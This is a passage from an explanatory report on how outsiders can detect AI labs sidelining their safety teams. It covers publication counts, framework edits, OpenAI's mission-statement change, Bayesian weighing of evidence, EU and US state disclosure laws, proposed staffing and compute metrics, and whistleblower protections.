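That last distinction helps outsiders spot sidelining. A lab has commercial reasons to keep studying how to make a chatbot follow instructions, even if nobody listens to its safety team. It has fewer reasons to pay for research that no customer wants, so a cut there would be stronger evidence than a fall in the total count. Delaney and Guest's counts are more than two years old, and the labs' incentives may have changed since then.

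A newer count shows how much a lab's total depends on its general publishing policy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared AI companies with leading universities. After adjusting for shared authorship, it counted 64 papers on generative AI from OpenAI, 62 from Anthropic, and 969 from Google DeepMind and the rest of Google combined. The study found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and suggested that DeepMind's move from pure research towards Gemini was part of the reason. DeepMind's safety researchers might therefore publish less because the whole company does, even if their compute and authority haven't changed.

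The share of a lab's published papers that are about safety can mislead outsiders, as the count can. Suppose a lab writes 10 safety papers and 90 others each year and publishes them all. If it starts withholding 60 of the others because competitors could use them, safety rises from 10% of its published papers to 25%, although nobody has done any more safety work.

The kinds of work published as safety research also change over time. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which tracked papers across the field rather than by lab, found that interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models, and on modelling threats, rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical kind, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The early percentages are less reliable for years with few papers, but the change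 is large enough that a lab could publish as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2020 after dropping most of the topics it studied in 2020.

Outsiders can also undercount safety papers by looking in too few places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from the websites of 35 safety labs and researchers, because no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety and much of the newest work is never presented at a peer-reviewed conference. Anthropic's alignment researchers post much of their work on a separate blog, so a count of the papers on the company's main research page would miss it.

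A lab can inflate its count of safety papers by splitting one project into three papers or by calling a product improvement safety research. It can also lower the count by stopping researchers from publishing. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, a drop in papers would reflect less freedom to publish rather than less compute. Author lists may be more useful than totals because they show whether experienced people still lead projects or now appear only as helpers.

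### Safety reports and frameworks

When a lab releases a model, it often publishes a report on the tests it ran. A report that appears on release day suggests that testing finished beforehand. If the report appears three weeks later, it might mean that testing was unfinished at release, or only that the report was still being edited. Timing is one of the signs outsiders can check soonest, since they can compare the two dates as soon as the report is out.

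Checking whether the lab tested the version it released, how long the testers had it, and whether tests from the previous report have disappeared is more useful than judging a report by its length. A 200-page report might contain 150 pages of results on the model's mathematical ability, and a 30-page one might describe every test for dangerous abilities in detail. A lab that wants to look punctual can publish a short summary on release day and promise the rest later, or call the release a "preview" and publish no report until the official launch. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before, but an industry-wide decline doesn't show which lab's testers had less time.

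Edits to safety frameworks are more direct evidence of a change in authority. If a lab deletes the requirement that its head of safety approve a release, she loses a formal power on a known date. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades labs on safety.

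Outsiders should compare the old and new texts themselves, because a lab writes its own list of changes. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that OpenAI removed a provision from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 without noting this in the change log. The wiki is a secondary source, but anyone with both versions can check the claim. A framework may also differ from what managers do. They may ignore a strict rule, or keep asking for a safety lead's approval after the rule requiring it has gone. A lab can also write "leadership" where it used to name a post, which lets it later move the responsibility without editing the framework.

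The institute's grades combine many of these signs. For the 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect that OpenAI merged safety with research in July or that Google moved the responsibility team in August. The method also favours labs that publish a lot and answer surveys well.

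The grades can still count in a lab's favour. Good published tests are some evidence that the testers still have staff and access to models, but weaker evidence that anyone acts on the results. An overall grade is harder to interpret because it combines many topics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity", and a year later the institute gave the company a C, as Axios reported. That grade covers six areas, including current harms and information sharing, so it can't show whether OpenAI followed the advice.

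### Did OpenAI drop safety from its tax filings?

OpenAI's nonprofit has to file a tax return every year, and early in 2026 several writers noticed that its mission statement there no longer mentioned safety. Fortune (2026) reported that the word "safely" had been in every previous filing and that the company had removed it.

OpenAI did delete "safely" from its mission statement, but the history given for the wording is wrong. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the wording for every year from 2016 to 2024. OpenAI had referred to "safe AI technology" since 2016 but added "safely" only in 2022. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 contains both. The 2024 return replaces the whole statement with one sentence: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

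OpenAI's shortened mission statement doesn't show that safety is no longer one of its main activities, even though the box on the form asks for the organisation's "mission or most significant activities". The second page of the same return describes those activities at length. It reports grants for alignment and safety research, the creation of the Safety and Security Committee, a new method for training models to follow safety rules, and two papers on red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). Four of the five milestones it lists for 2024 mention safety in some way.

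In an article published by The Fletcher School at Tufts University, Alnoor Ebrahim took the change as an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting profit above the safety of its products. He also noted that OpenAI's website still mentions safety when discussing the mission. The deletion may matter legally because, as Willison points out, the tax authority can use the statement to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose.

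The return is almost no evidence of how OpenAI treats its safety staff. The organisation that files it had one employee in 2024 and spent about $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants, while the researchers work for the companies it controls. Altman signed the return in November 2025, more than ten months after the end of the year it covers. A lab can also control this sign more easily than any other, since a lawyer could put "safely" back next year without the safety staff getting any more chips.

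### What testimony adds

Court testimony can reveal a decision that left no other public trace. Harrison Dupré reported, for example, that Murati described in her deposition a false assurance about safety review, which outsiders could not have discovered from staff profiles or paper counts.

But testimony is slow and covers only what the lawsuit is about. Campbell testified about the end of AGI Readiness 19 months after it happened. According to Wang, the judge warned the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so they had little reason to go through years of compute requests. Each side also chooses witnesses and questions that help its case. A lab can prepare its witnesses, or settle before they testify.

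### Combining the signs

An outsider who sees several weak signs can combine them using likelihood ratios. The starting odds are the chance that the lab is sidelining its safety team divided by the chance that it isn't. A 20% chance gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each sign gives the new odds. The new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

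All the numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often labs sideline safety teams or how often each sign appears.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of sidelining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Reorganisation | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Long leadership vacancy | 2 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Documented refusals of resources | 6 | 4.5 | 82% |

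The refusals matter more than the other two signs put together. The result also depends on the starting estimate, since the same three signs would raise a 5% estimate to 49% and a 50% estimate to 95%.

The 82% is too high if the signs share a cause. Suppose the head of safety leaves to care for a sick parent, and the lab reorganises the team while it looks for a successor. A healthy lab that reorganises for this reason will nearly always have a vacancy too, so the vacancy adds little once the outsider knows about the reorganisation. If the vacancy's ratio is 1.1, the three signs together give 71%.

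The result also overstates the case if the reports of refusals come from one unhappy person. Suppose outsiders would find documented refusals at 60% of labs that sideline their safety teams and at 10% of those that don't, which gives the ratio of 6. Now suppose they have only a former employee's word, and there is a 30% chance that this person would complain of refusals whatever had happened. Outsiders would then hear the complaint at 72% of sidelining labs (30%, plus 60% of the remaining 70%) and at 37% of the others, so the ratio falls to about 1.9. With the vacancy's ratio still at 1.1, the probability of sidelining is now 45%, and outsiders no longer have good reason to think it more likely than not.

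Ten articles that repeat this person's complaint are still one source. If the person also told reporters that the reorganisation was a demotion and that the vacancy was deliberate, those claims come from the same source too. Documents help because they depend less on the source's honesty, although someone chose which ones to leak.

Signs that a lab is not sidelining its safety staff have ratios below 1. If the lab then delays a valuable release because its testers found a problem, and such a delay is 0.3 times as likely at a sidelining lab as at a healthy one, the probability of sidelining falls from 45% to 19%. A lack of public reports is much weaker evidence. If only one in ten cases of documented refusals became public, outsiders would hear of them at 6% of sidelining labs and 1% of the others, so hearing nothing would lower the starting 20% only to about 19%.

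### Ranking the signs

The ratios in this table are also illustrative, but the order is based on how directly each sign relates to resources, access or authority, and how easily a lab could fake it.

| Sign | Illustrative ratio | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Documented refusals of compute, staff or access | 6 | Managers refused every team |
| Sworn account of managers bypassing safety staff | 4 | It happened only once |
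| Framework edit that removes safety staff's say over releases | 3 | Managers had never followed the old rule |
| Falling safety share of technical staff, under a fixed definition | 2.5 | AI tools now do some of the testing |
| Long vacancy at the head of safety | 2 | Few people can do the job |
| Safety report weeks after a release | 1.8 | Testing finished on time but writing did not |
| Reorganisation | 1.5 | The team gains better access to models |
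| Fewer safety papers | 1.3 | The lab publishes less of everything |
| Fewer safety job advertisements | 1.2 | The lab has filled its posts |
| Safety missing from a mission statement | 1.1 | Lawyers shortened the text |
| Good grade from outside experts | 0.8 | The lab is good at publishing |
| Safety staff describe better access under their own names | 0.7 | They want to please their employer |
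| Costly delay to a release over a safety finding | 0.3 | The lab feared regulators |

How much a sign proves can depend on its details. A reorganisation that takes away the safety team's budget belongs near the top of the table, but a change of name alone proves very little. Several of the strongest signs could come from insiders, but that depends on whether staff can speak safely.

Outsiders should withhold judgement if their conclusion depends on one source. To test this, they can remove everything from their most important source and recalculate the probability. If it stays above, say, 60%, and at least one remaining sign directly concerns resources, access or authority, they can reasonably say that the lab is probably sidelining its safety team. In the example, removing the refusals lowers the probability from 82% to 43%, so an outsider should wait. If a second, independent set of documents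 showed the same refusals, removing the first set would leave the probability at 82%, or at 71% if the reorganisation and the vacancy shared a cause.

Outsiders should apply the same test before concluding that a lab is not sidelining its safety staff. One delayed launch can make a lab look much safer, so they should check whether the probability of sidelining would still be low, perhaps under 10%, without that evidence. If the probability falls between the two limits, they can still report the specific facts they are sure of, such as how long a post has been empty or which sentence a lab deleted from its framework.

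## What must labs disclose about their safety staff, and what more could they be asked?

Outsiders could guess less if labs had to report what happens to their safety staff. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly require labs to describe how they manage risk. They set no minimum size for a safety team. A lab can usually shrink its team without telling the public, though European regulators have the best chance of finding out.

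### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models. Companies can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice or by showing compliance in some other way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's power to demand information from companies was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

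The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains a commitment on who in a company is responsible for risk. Under this commitment, which resembles the three-lines model, executives such as the head of research are responsible for the risks their work creates, another executive monitors how they manage those risks, internal auditors check both, and a board committee oversees everyone. A company that follows this arrangement automatically counts as meeting that part of the Code, but the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for research or product development.

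This condition could be a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic. Glaese is OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, and Kaplan, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, also helps lead its research. If either were the only executive monitoring risk, that person's company could not use this easy route. It could still argue that a different arrangement suits its structure, or give the monitoring to someone else, such as a chief risk officer.

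Signatories also commit to having their boards or top managers oversee whether the people responsible for risk get appropriate resources, which the Code lists as staff, money, information and compute. These cover three of the five things a safety team's influence depends on, so the Code is unusually relevant to sidelining. But "appropriate" is open to a lot of argument, and the Code sets no figure for any of these resources.

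Most of the resulting information goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. A company's safety framework must describe who is responsible for what, and each update needs a changelog with reasons, according to the unofficial copy in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. At least once a year, the company must assess whether it has followed the framework and record any cases where it has not.

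For each new model, the company sends the AI Office a report that describes, among other things, the access and resources its internal testers had. It updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The public gets only summaries of these documents, without commercially sensitive details, and only if publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

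Suppose a lab cuts its testing team from 40 people to 25 and keeps the same head. The framework still describes the same responsibilities, so the lab may have nothing to update. But the lab has to describe the testers' resources in its next model report, and an official who compared that report with the previous one might notice the cut. If the smaller team could no longer do what the lab promised in its framework, the lab would have to assess the problem without waiting for the yearly review. The public would probably not learn about the cut or any assessment.

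The official would need time to make that comparison. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in 2025 that the AI Office's staff were excellent but few, and constantly faced urgent deadlines. The experts wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### State laws and OpenAI's agreements

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties fall on developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. The subject closest to staffing is "internal governance practices", in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. A lab could cover this subject with a paragraph about who approves releases.

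If a lab makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law does not define the term, as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. Deleting the safety lead's power to approve releases from the framework would probably count, so the law should help outsiders find out when such a change was made and question it. But this rule does not require a lab to publish anything if it loses half its testers without editing the framework.

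SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a lab follows its framework, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith. Suppose a framework says that an independent team tests every model, and the lab then moves that team under the head of training. Leaving that claim online could then break the law. A cautious lawyer might change "an independent team" to "qualified staff" and publish a reason for the change. Outsiders would learn about that edit, but the lab could then reorganise its testers again without having to revise the framework.

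California also receives summaries of the risks from labs' internal use of their own models, every three months unless a lab sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework must cover the same subjects, though labs must describe them "in detail". Labs must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to name the company's main owners and three contacts, but not any safety staff.

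However, the statement must also include anything else the office requires, and a lab must renew it after any material change. If the office asked for the number of safety staff and the name of their head, a large cut or a vacancy would probably trigger a new filing. No other American rule described here gives regulators such an easy way to learn that a team has shrunk. But the office has many other things to do first. It got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

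Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors will see unredacted versions of what a lab publishes and report on whether the lab substantially complied, according to Wilson Sonsini. They may have no financial interest in the lab beyond their fee, which cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill.

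*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the auditors will check each company against its own framework. If a lab commits in its framework to a staffed testing team that reports to the board, an auditor can check whether one exists. If the commitment is only to "appropriate testing", a lab with five testers may pass as easily as one with fifty. Audits therefore give careful labs a reason to write less specific frameworks, unless regulators also say what a framework must contain.

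OpenAI has further obligations under the conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California set when they allowed it to restructure in October 2025. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The conditions are public, but they cover the committee's powers rather than staff numbers, and what managers tell the committee isn't public. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which might include a new committee charter but probably not a smaller testing team.

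| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who sees the information | Must the lab report a smaller team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to signatories | Mostly the AI Office | Not directly, but model reports describe testers' resources |
| California SB 53 | In force | The public sees the framework, the state sees internal-use risks | Only if the framework changes materially |
| OpenAI's conditions | In force | The committee, and the attorneys general for some changes | Probably not |
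| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | The public sees the framework, a state office sees the disclosure statement | Only if the office asks for staff numbers |
| Illinois law | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Auditors see unredacted documents | Only if the framework promises a particular team |

### What other fields ask

American prosecutors have a better list of questions than any of these laws provides. The 2024 version of the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions for prosecutors to ask when a company under investigation says it took compliance seriously. They ask whether managers have denied compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds. They ask whether those staff report directly to anyone on the board, and whether senior managers sit in on those meetings. They also ask how compliance staff compare with other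 departments in pay and rank, and how many have left.

A lab could answer all of these questions about its safety staff. But prosecutors ask them only after they suspect wrongdoing, and the answers usually stay private. The list mainly gives companies a reason to keep records, because a company may look worse if it cannot explain a refusal.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advised in 2015 that a bank's board or risk committee should approve any removal of its chief risk officer, and that the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. If OpenAI had followed a similar rule for its head of Preparedness, it would presumably have had to announce Mądry's reassignment in July 2024. The rule would also need to cover people who leave by choice, as Candela did. It would not have helped Cathcart, whom Washington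 Mutual's managers sidelined while he still held his post.

The GDPR, the European data protection law, protects data protection officers while they are in the job. Many organisations must appoint one to check how they handle personal data. These organisations must give the officer enough resources and let them report directly to the highest level of management. They may not tell the officer what to conclude, or dismiss or penalise them for doing the work.

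In 2023, 25 European regulators asked organisations and their officers how this worked in practice, and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board published the results in January 2024. They were fairly encouraging, as most officers said they had the skills and independence they needed. But some lacked resources despite their legal right to them, held other jobs that conflicted with the role, or seldom reported to top management. These problems may be more common than the replies suggest, because respondents had reason to make their organisations sound compliant. Still, European regulators now know roughly how these officers fare, and nobody has comparable information about safety staff at AI labs.

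### What investors learn about executives

A company that sells shares to the American public must name its directors and executive officers and publish the pay of the best-paid ones. Anthropic took on these duties with its October 2026 filing. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it is stronger evidence than a blog post.

These rules reveal little about safety staff who are not top executives. Even Kaplan's pay would be hard to interpret, because he is a co-founder and helps lead research. Bank filings likewise reveal little about most risk officers, who are not among the best-paid executives.

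A publicly traded company normally has four business days to report the departure of its chief executive, finance chief or another executive whose pay it has to publish. It would not have to report the departure of the head of a testing team unless the loss was important enough to investors. A lab could close this gap by naming its head of safety as an executive officer and promising to announce any change in the post within four business days. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no technical secrets.

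### Metrics, surveys and audits

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Three of these metrics, though designed for another purpose, would help detect sidelining: the number of researchers in each team, how a lab divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute.

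The staff count is the easiest to produce, because personnel departments already have the records. Chan and colleagues would leave out business and legal staff, as well as people who build products on top of existing models, so a lab would find it harder to inflate its safety team with product engineers. A smaller team could mean that the lab is sidelining safety, but it could also mean that AI tools now do some of the work, which is what the metric was meant to detect. To tell which, outsiders would need to know whether the remaining staff still complete their tests on time.

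The compute metric divides a lab's use among evaluation, experiments, internal use, service to customers and several stages of training, with no separate category for safety. A test for biological weapons knowledge would count as evaluation, alongside a test of mathematical ability, and alignment research would count as experiments. To report safety compute separately, a lab would have to label each job by purpose as well as activity, and people would argue about the purpose labels.

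Chan and colleagues' spending metric is the percentage of a lab's research spending, including salaries, that goes to compute. A lab that spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on other research costs has a compute share of 75%. Comparing this share across teams could make the metric more useful for detecting sidelining. If the safety team spends $40 million on compute and $60 million on salaries and other costs, its share is 40%. This may be reasonable, since some safety work, such as interviewing biologists, doesn't need compute. But if the share was 60% a year earlier and the team still does the same kind of work, its researchers have probably lost compute.

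Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of this information confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Such totals would be of little use for spotting a lab that is sidelining its safety staff. If one lab halved its safety team's compute while four others increased theirs, the total could still rise. A regulator would need each lab's figures, even if it never published them.

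Published scores can also put pressure on labs. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index includes a company survey, which lets labs describe practices they have not published. Answering is voluntary, so labs can leave out whatever they want to hide. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators. In its 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. But the indicators mostly concern the model, such as its training data and permitted uses, so a lab could score well while giving its testers too little compute.

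An auditor can see evidence that a lab would never put in a survey. In *Frontier AI auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and dozens of co-authors argued for rigorous outside audits of labs' safety and security practices. Auditors could compare staff lists, compute logs and release decisions with what the lab says in public. The lab should not be able to choose which teams the auditor interviews. The auditor should also be free to say publicly if the lab refuses access, just as METR was free to mention Anthropic's redactions.

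### Six metrics a lab could report

Six figures together would give outsiders most of what they need to judge whether a lab is sidelining its safety staff, though no single one would be enough. They would work best if an outside auditor checked them and the lab published the results every quarter.

| Metric | Formula | Frequency | Who checks it | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research staff | Safety staff ÷ all research and engineering staff, in full-time posts | Quarterly | Auditor, from personnel records | Give product engineers safety titles |
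| Delivered compute | Compute the safety staff received ÷ compute the lab promised them | Quarterly | Auditor, from usage logs | Promise less, or deliver old chips |
| Refused requests | Share of safety requests refused ÷ share of other teams' requests refused | Quarterly | Auditor, from forms and messages | Discourage people from asking |
| Vacancy | Days without a permanent head of safety | At each change, and quarterly | Anyone, if the lab publishes names and dates | Appoint a permanent head with no authority |
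| Distance from the board | Number of managers between the head of safety and the board | At each change | Board committee | Draw a direct line to the board that nobody uses |
| Objections overruled | Written objections overruled ÷ written objections decided | Quarterly | Internal auditors, with staff interviews | Discourage people from writing objections down |

Three of the metrics need care. An interim head should count as a vacancy, because otherwise a lab could go a year without a permanent head and still report the post as filled. The metric on requests should cover staff and early access to models as well as compute. And a lab should publish the number of objections along with the percentage overruled, because a lab where nobody objected could also report that none were overruled.

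Here are the results for an imaginary lab over two quarters. Between the first quarter and the second, its head of safety leaves, and the lab has her team report to the head of research instead of the chief executive.

| Metric | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research staff | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 108 of 2,400 (4.5%) |
| Delivered compute | 45,000 of 50,000 units (90%) | 30,000 of 50,000 units (60%) |
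| Refused requests, safety | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Refused requests, other teams | 40 of 200 (20%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| Ratio of the two refusal rates | 1 | 3 |
| Vacancy | 0 days | 61 days |
| Distance from the board | 1 manager | 2 managers |
| Objections overruled | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

The lab could truthfully announce that its safety team grew by 8% and that staff raised fewer than half as many objections as before. The other figures in the table are much less flattering. They include the loss of a third of the team's compute, which counts as sidelining under the definition used here, whatever the reason.

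The lab might say that a broken cluster left everyone short. An auditor could test this by calculating how much compute the other teams received. If they still got about 90%, the lab took the safety team's chips or let other jobs go first. The refusals also point to different treatment. If each safety request had the same 20% chance of refusal as everyone else's, managers would refuse six or more out of ten less than 1% of the time. But the ten requests may have been unusually large, so the auditor should read them.

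The other changes are weaker evidence. The vacancy and the extra manager may have followed from one resignation, and the drop of half a percentage point in the safety team's share of staff could be due to slow hiring. There are too few objections to compare as percentages. The fall in their number from five to two is more worrying, especially as requests for resources also halved. Either the safety staff had fewer problems that quarter, or they had stopped expecting anyone to listen. Confidential interviews could help show which.

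The same lab could make its second quarter look better without changing anything important. If it counts 40 product engineers who write content filters as safety staff, the safety share rises to 6.2%. If it quietly lowers the compute promise to 32,000 units, it has delivered 94% of what it promised. Managers could tell researchers to discuss requests informally before filing them. If researchers then file only four and one is refused, the refusal ratio falls from 3 to 1.25. The lab could give a junior researcher the title of permanent head of safety, which would cut the vacancy to a few days.

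An auditor can undo some of this by making the lab recalculate the previous quarter whenever it changes a definition. If the same 40 engineers were there in the first quarter, the share under the new definition was 7% then and has still fallen since. The auditor should also report the original compute promise beside the new one, and ask a sample of researchers whether anyone talked them out of a request. The appointment of a junior head is harder to detect with a formula, but outsiders could see the name and judge for themselves.

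### The labs' objections

Labs could reasonably object that some of these figures should stay secret. Chan and colleagues rate compute use as highly sensitive because it shows competitors how many resources a lab has and how productively it uses them. They also think publishing salaries could cause trouble among staff. But labs can publish five of the six metrics as ratios, days or numbers of managers, which reveal much less. For compute, a lab could publish "60% of what we promised" and give the units only to the auditor. Safety staff's objections may describe dangerous abilities or security flaws, so the lab should publish only their number and outcome.

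Labs may also worry that agreeing to exchange such information could breach competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of antitrust action can deter labs from cooperating on safety, even when their fears are not well founded. Sending the figures separately to a regulator or an auditor should reduce this problem, because no lab would have to give confidential data to a rival.

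Cost is a weaker objection for companies this large. They already track their staff and compute, and Chan and colleagues think compiling the staff count would need very little new infrastructure. Classifying compute jobs and interviewing staff would take more work. Small companies might struggle with this, but a disclosure rule could apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the state laws' heaviest duties already do. The shortage of qualified government staff may matter more, since New York's office has only just started hiring.

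Relabelling is the most serious problem, for critics as well as labs. An honest lab with a narrow definition of safety would look worse than a rival with a broad one, so the safety share is a poor way to rank labs. The metrics are better for comparing a lab with its own past, provided the definition stays the same. Delivered compute and refused requests depend less on labels than the staff share does, because they start from what the lab promised and what its researchers asked for.

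A lab may also object that fixed rules will soon be outdated because AI changes so fast. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency partly on the ground that technology outpaces detailed rules. This is a reason not to require labs to employ 200 safety staff or devote a fifth of their compute to safety, but it is not a reason to reject the six metrics, which let a lab shrink its safety team as long as it reports doing so.

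## Can staff safely tell outsiders that their team is being sidelined?

Even an auditor with full access to a lab's records can miss requests and objections that staff never put in writing. Outsiders can learn about these only from the people involved. The law gives those people some protection if they report a danger or a broken rule to a regulator, but much less if they tell a reporter that their team has lost its compute.

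### How far to trust an insider

A safety researcher knows what she asked for, who refused, what reason they gave, and whether her team has stopped asking. But she usually sees only her own part of the company, so she may not know whether managers refused other teams just as often.

Insiders may also have a grievance or a new employer. Fortune reported that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Leike announced his new job within two weeks of complaining about OpenAI's safety culture. His complaint may still have been accurate, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI for researchers and customers, partly on its reputation for safety.

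Shares in the old employer can bias a witness too. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that when another member of OpenAI's safety staff resigned in October 2026, some people on X demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose their shareholdings. Criticism is more credible from someone who still owns shares, because it could lose them money, while someone who has sold them can speak freely but also loses less by exaggerating.

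Specific claims are worth much more than general ones. An auditor can check a claim that managers refused a particular test in March, but not a claim that a company is reckless. An email that a researcher sent at the time is better still, especially if she wrote it before she fell out with her managers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "Right to Warn", about the risks of AI and the difficulty of discussing them in public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details.

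### Agreements that keep staff quiet

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, and that the agreement prohibited even mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later counted OpenAI's departing safety staff, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

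Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take them. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and said it was removing the term from its exit papers. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the silence of people who left before then.

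The release did not cover confidentiality. "Right to Warn" complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped its signatories from raising concerns outside their companies, the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. It asked AI companies to commit to four principles that would protect critics and whistleblowers, according to VentureBeat. Companies have good reasons to keep secrets from their rivals. But to check a complaint about sidelining, an outsider would need to know the team's quota, its test results and the date it received a model, which are usually confidential. This may explain some of the vagueness that Platformer noticed.

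American law protects some disclosures. A company may not use a contract to stop employees from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using contracts this way. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make legally protected disclosures. A 2016 federal law also lets employees reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law.

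### What the whistleblower laws cover

A lab breaks no general law by giving its alignment team fewer chips or a new manager. "Right to Warn" argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it mostly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

California's SB 53 goes a little further. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most of a lab's testers. They may report that the lab has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

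Suppose a lab halves its biology testers' compute shortly before a launch. If a tester has good reason to think that the model could help someone make a pathogen, and that nobody will finish the test, she can probably report a specific danger. An alignment researcher at the same lab who lost just as much compute would struggle to describe one, because his work concerns models that do not exist yet.

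He might have a better case if the lab had broken its own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. If the lab promised in its framework that an alignment team would examine every model, and the team no longer has the chips to do it, he can report a violation. If the lab promised only "appropriate research", he probably can't, so a vague framework protects employees less.

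SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the lab who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators or friends at other labs. Nor does it cover a recruiter who knows that managers have frozen every safety post, because assessing risk is not her job. An older California law protects all employees, but mainly when they report that their employer has broken the law.

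Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who reported every month on what they are doing about the report, and tell their directors and officers about such reports every quarter. This could help a safety team whose manager is blocking its complaints.

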